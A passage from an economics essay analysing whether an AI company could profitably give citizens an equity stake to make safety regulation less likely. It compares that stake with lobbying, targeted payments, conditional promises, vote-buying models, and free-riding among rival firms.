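Suppose the stake reduces the rule's chance of passing from 50% to 40%. Then Δp is 0.1, θq is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and the necessary loss falls from $424 billion to about $353 billion. The correction matters, but the stake is still expensive because the necessary loss is 41% of the company's value.

These calculations assume the company cares only about its average result. Founders and employees who have most of their wealth in its shares might pay more than the calculations justify to avoid ruin, as people do for fire insurance. Investors who also hold shares in many other companies have much less reason to do so.

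### What could reverse the result

A stake might protect a company from several threats at once. Sanders's bill would take half of OpenAI's stock, worth $426 billion at the March valuation, which happens to be almost exactly the loss that would justify a 5% stake in the main example. If people who already receive a dividend became less interested in taking half the company, the stake could pay for itself without stopping any safety rules. But it would have to make the bill 10 percentage points less likely to become law, which is impossible if the bill has only a 3% chance. This works only if the company thinks a tax like Sanders's has a serious chance. A gift could also make a larger transfer more likely, because once OpenAI accepted that the public deserved 5%, its opponents could argue for a larger share.

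Smaller threats can also add up. Suppose a stake lasts for decades, during which legislators propose 30 rules that would each cost the company $40 billion. If the stake made each rule 4 points less likely to pass, it would save $48 billion on average, slightly more than it cost. Lobbyists would also work on all 30 rules, so the 4 points have to be in addition to whatever they achieve. Savings decades from now are also worth less than savings today.

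Targeting would reduce the cost much more. A House district has about 760,000 residents, so giving $125 to everyone in 30 closely fought districts would cost about $2.9 billion. If this still made the company 10 percentage points more likely to avoid a rule, the rule would have to threaten only about $27 billion, or 3% of the company's value, for the payments to be worthwhile. But the company would have to guess which districts will be close in future elections and explain to everyone else why they got nothing. It would also have little influence over the Senate, presidents or agencies.

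*Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) models two parties that take turns raising their offers to voters until one gives up. When the parties can only promise payments that depend on winning, the money goes to voters near the median, who cost the least to win over. An automation company would also benefit from concentrating its money on people who are nearly indifferent to a rule, but it can't easily identify them, and a public wealth fund pays the strongest supporters and opponents the same amount.

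A company could promise everyone $125 if the rule fails, and pay nothing if it passes. If the company has a 60% chance of defeating the rule, the promise costs $25.6 billion on average instead of $42.6 billion, and the necessary loss falls to $254 billion. The promise would also give people more to lose, because a rule that halved OpenAI's value would take $62.50 from someone with $125 in shares but the full $125 from someone with the promise.

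In the model by Dekel and colleagues, such promises can become expensive when both sides make them. Total payments tend to be substantially higher than when parties buy votes up front, because each party keeps raising its promises until the other will no longer match them. An automation company's opponents could promise voters a share of a new automation tax that the company would pay. If the tax would raise more than $125 a person, they could outbid the company.

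A company might also give people benefits that are worth more to them than they cost the company to provide. For example, it might spend $30 a year to provide a software subscription that is worth as much to a household as a $100 dividend. Some benefits add nothing to what the company spends on winning political support, because it would have provided them anyway to attract customers or keep staff. But, like a dividend, such a benefit helps the company oppose a rule only if people think the rule threatens the benefit.

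Finally, the company could sell the stake instead of donating it. If the government bought 5% of OpenAI at a 20% discount, the owners would give up only $8.5 billion. The US government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 under a law that subsidises chipmaking, so Intel also got public money. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, Axios reported, in a boom that lifted chip companies generally. Taxpayers did very well from that purchase, but a stake that gains value like this may cost the other owners much more than they expected when they agreed to it.

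### Paying only for decisive votes

In theory, a company could defeat a rule for almost nothing. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes can get a group to vote against its own interests at no cost.

An earlier version of the article, Dal Bó (2004), gives the example of three neighbours who own a green space together. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and fill it with houses. The sale would cost each neighbour $10,000 and needs two votes out of three. The developer promises each of them one cent for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive.

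If the other two neighbours vote the same way, the third neighbour's vote can't change the result, so voting yes earns a cent. If the other two split, a yes vote decides the sale, but the developer pays that neighbour full compensation and a cent on top. Voting yes therefore always leaves a neighbour a cent better off. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays three cents for a sale that costs the neighbours $30,000. Talking beforehand doesn't help them unless they can make a binding agreement, because each would still gain a cent by breaking an informal one.

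The trick also works in larger groups, unless the decision must be unanimous. In the earlier example, a rule would cost an automation company $20 billion and save each of 250 million adults $160. The company could promise every adult one cent to vote against the rule, plus $160 if their vote was decisive. In theory the rule would fail, and the company would pay $2.5 million, about what Anthropic spends on lobbying in four months.

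A secret ballot prevents this, because the company can't see who voted no and so can't pay only them. It can still promise money to particular people on condition that the rule fails. But each of those people now compares the promise with the full harm they would suffer, and the company has to compensate a majority. In Dal Bó's example, the developer's cost rises from three cents to just over $20,000. In the national example, the company would have to promise slightly more than $160 each to about 125 million people, or $20 billion in total, which is as much as the rule would have cost it.

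Federal law also forbids paying for votes in many elections. Under the US Code's *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023), anyone who pays or offers to pay a person to vote, not to vote, or to vote for or against a candidate can go to prison for up to a year, or two years if the violation was wilful. The same penalties apply to people who take the money. Another federal law bans payment in anything of monetary value, including lottery tickets, for registering or voting when a candidate for federal office is on the ballot. States have their own bans.

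A dividend that goes to every citizen, regardless of whether or how they vote, isn't a payment for a vote. The stakeholding strategy is therefore lawful in its ordinary form, but it is expensive because the company also pays people who will never help it. Rewarding whole neighbourhoods could get around the secret ballot, because their election results are public. *Pivotal Patronage* examines how politicians direct favours to the groups of voters that support them most. A company that offered a new park to the area with the most votes against a rule would be copying this method, but prosecutors might well treat the offer as an attempt to buy votes.

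Legislators usually vote in public, so an outsider can see which votes were decisive. Dal Bó suggests that this could also help explain Tullock's puzzle. But an explicit offer to a legislator would be bribery, and public voting lets constituents punish a legislator who votes against them. Influence costs more when the legislator has more to fear from constituents. Dal Bó thinks this is why it can make sense for citizens to vote in secret while their representatives vote in public.

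### When one company's gift protects its rivals

The break-even rule counts only the giver's own losses, but a regulation on automation usually affects several companies. Suppose a regulation would cost five equal companies $200 billion each, and one of them gives the public a $42.6 billion stake that makes the regulation 10 percentage points less likely. Each company's expected loss falls by $20 billion. The giver still ends up $22.6 billion worse off, while the other four benefit without giving anything.

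If all five companies split the cost of the same stake, each would pay about $8.5 billion and come out $11.5 billion ahead. But each would do better by letting the others pay. If one company refused and the stake shrank by a fifth, the rule might become 8 percentage points less likely instead of 10. The company that refused would then gain $16 billion without paying anything. The others have the same incentive, so the companies may never give citizens the stake.

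OpenAI therefore has a reason to want a law that requires its rivals to contribute too. But once Congress starts writing such a law, it can choose a much higher percentage, and Sanders has already proposed one.

A company that gives alone may gain an advantage over its rivals. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud-computing network io.net, told Axios that a public stake would give one AI company "a government stamp of approval" and hurt competition. If the government favoured OpenAI when awarding contracts or deciding which models could be released, the gift would act as a very expensive form of lobbying, and OpenAI might gain more from giving alone than the five-company example implies.

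Companies can free-ride on each other's lobbying too, but lobbying costs little enough that this matters much less. A company can also lobby for an exemption that fits only its own products, whereas citizens grateful for a stake are unlikely to oppose a rule in a way that helps only one AI company.

### Using both strategies

A company that has decided to spend $42.6 billion on a stake has little reason to save $0.2 billion on lobbyists, who can tell legislators how many of their voters would lose money. The company is therefore choosing between lobbying alone and lobbying with a stake, and the stake has to add enough protection to justify nearly its whole cost.

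Lobbying and a citizen stake could strengthen each other. A lobbyist's warning that voters will be angry is more believable if thousands of those voters have just written to complain about a smaller dividend. But the two can also replace each other, as votes and money do in Bombardini and Trebbi's model. If lobbying has already reduced a rule's chance of passing to 5%, even a stake that guaranteed the rule's defeat would lower that chance by only 5 percentage points. In that case, a stake is most useful against the rules that lobbyists are least able to stop.

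A company could also keep most of its budget for lobbying and give stakes only to places whose consent it needs. NorthPoint offered Hazle Township a total of $165 million over 15 years. That is a lot for one town, but 5% of OpenAI is now worth enough to make the same offer to nearly 380 towns.

Combining a citizens' dividend with lobbying carries a risk that neither carries alone. If a company sent people $5 a year while paying lobbyists to weaken the safety reviews most Americans want, a journalist could easily put both facts in one headline, and each year's payment might then remind people why they distrusted the company.
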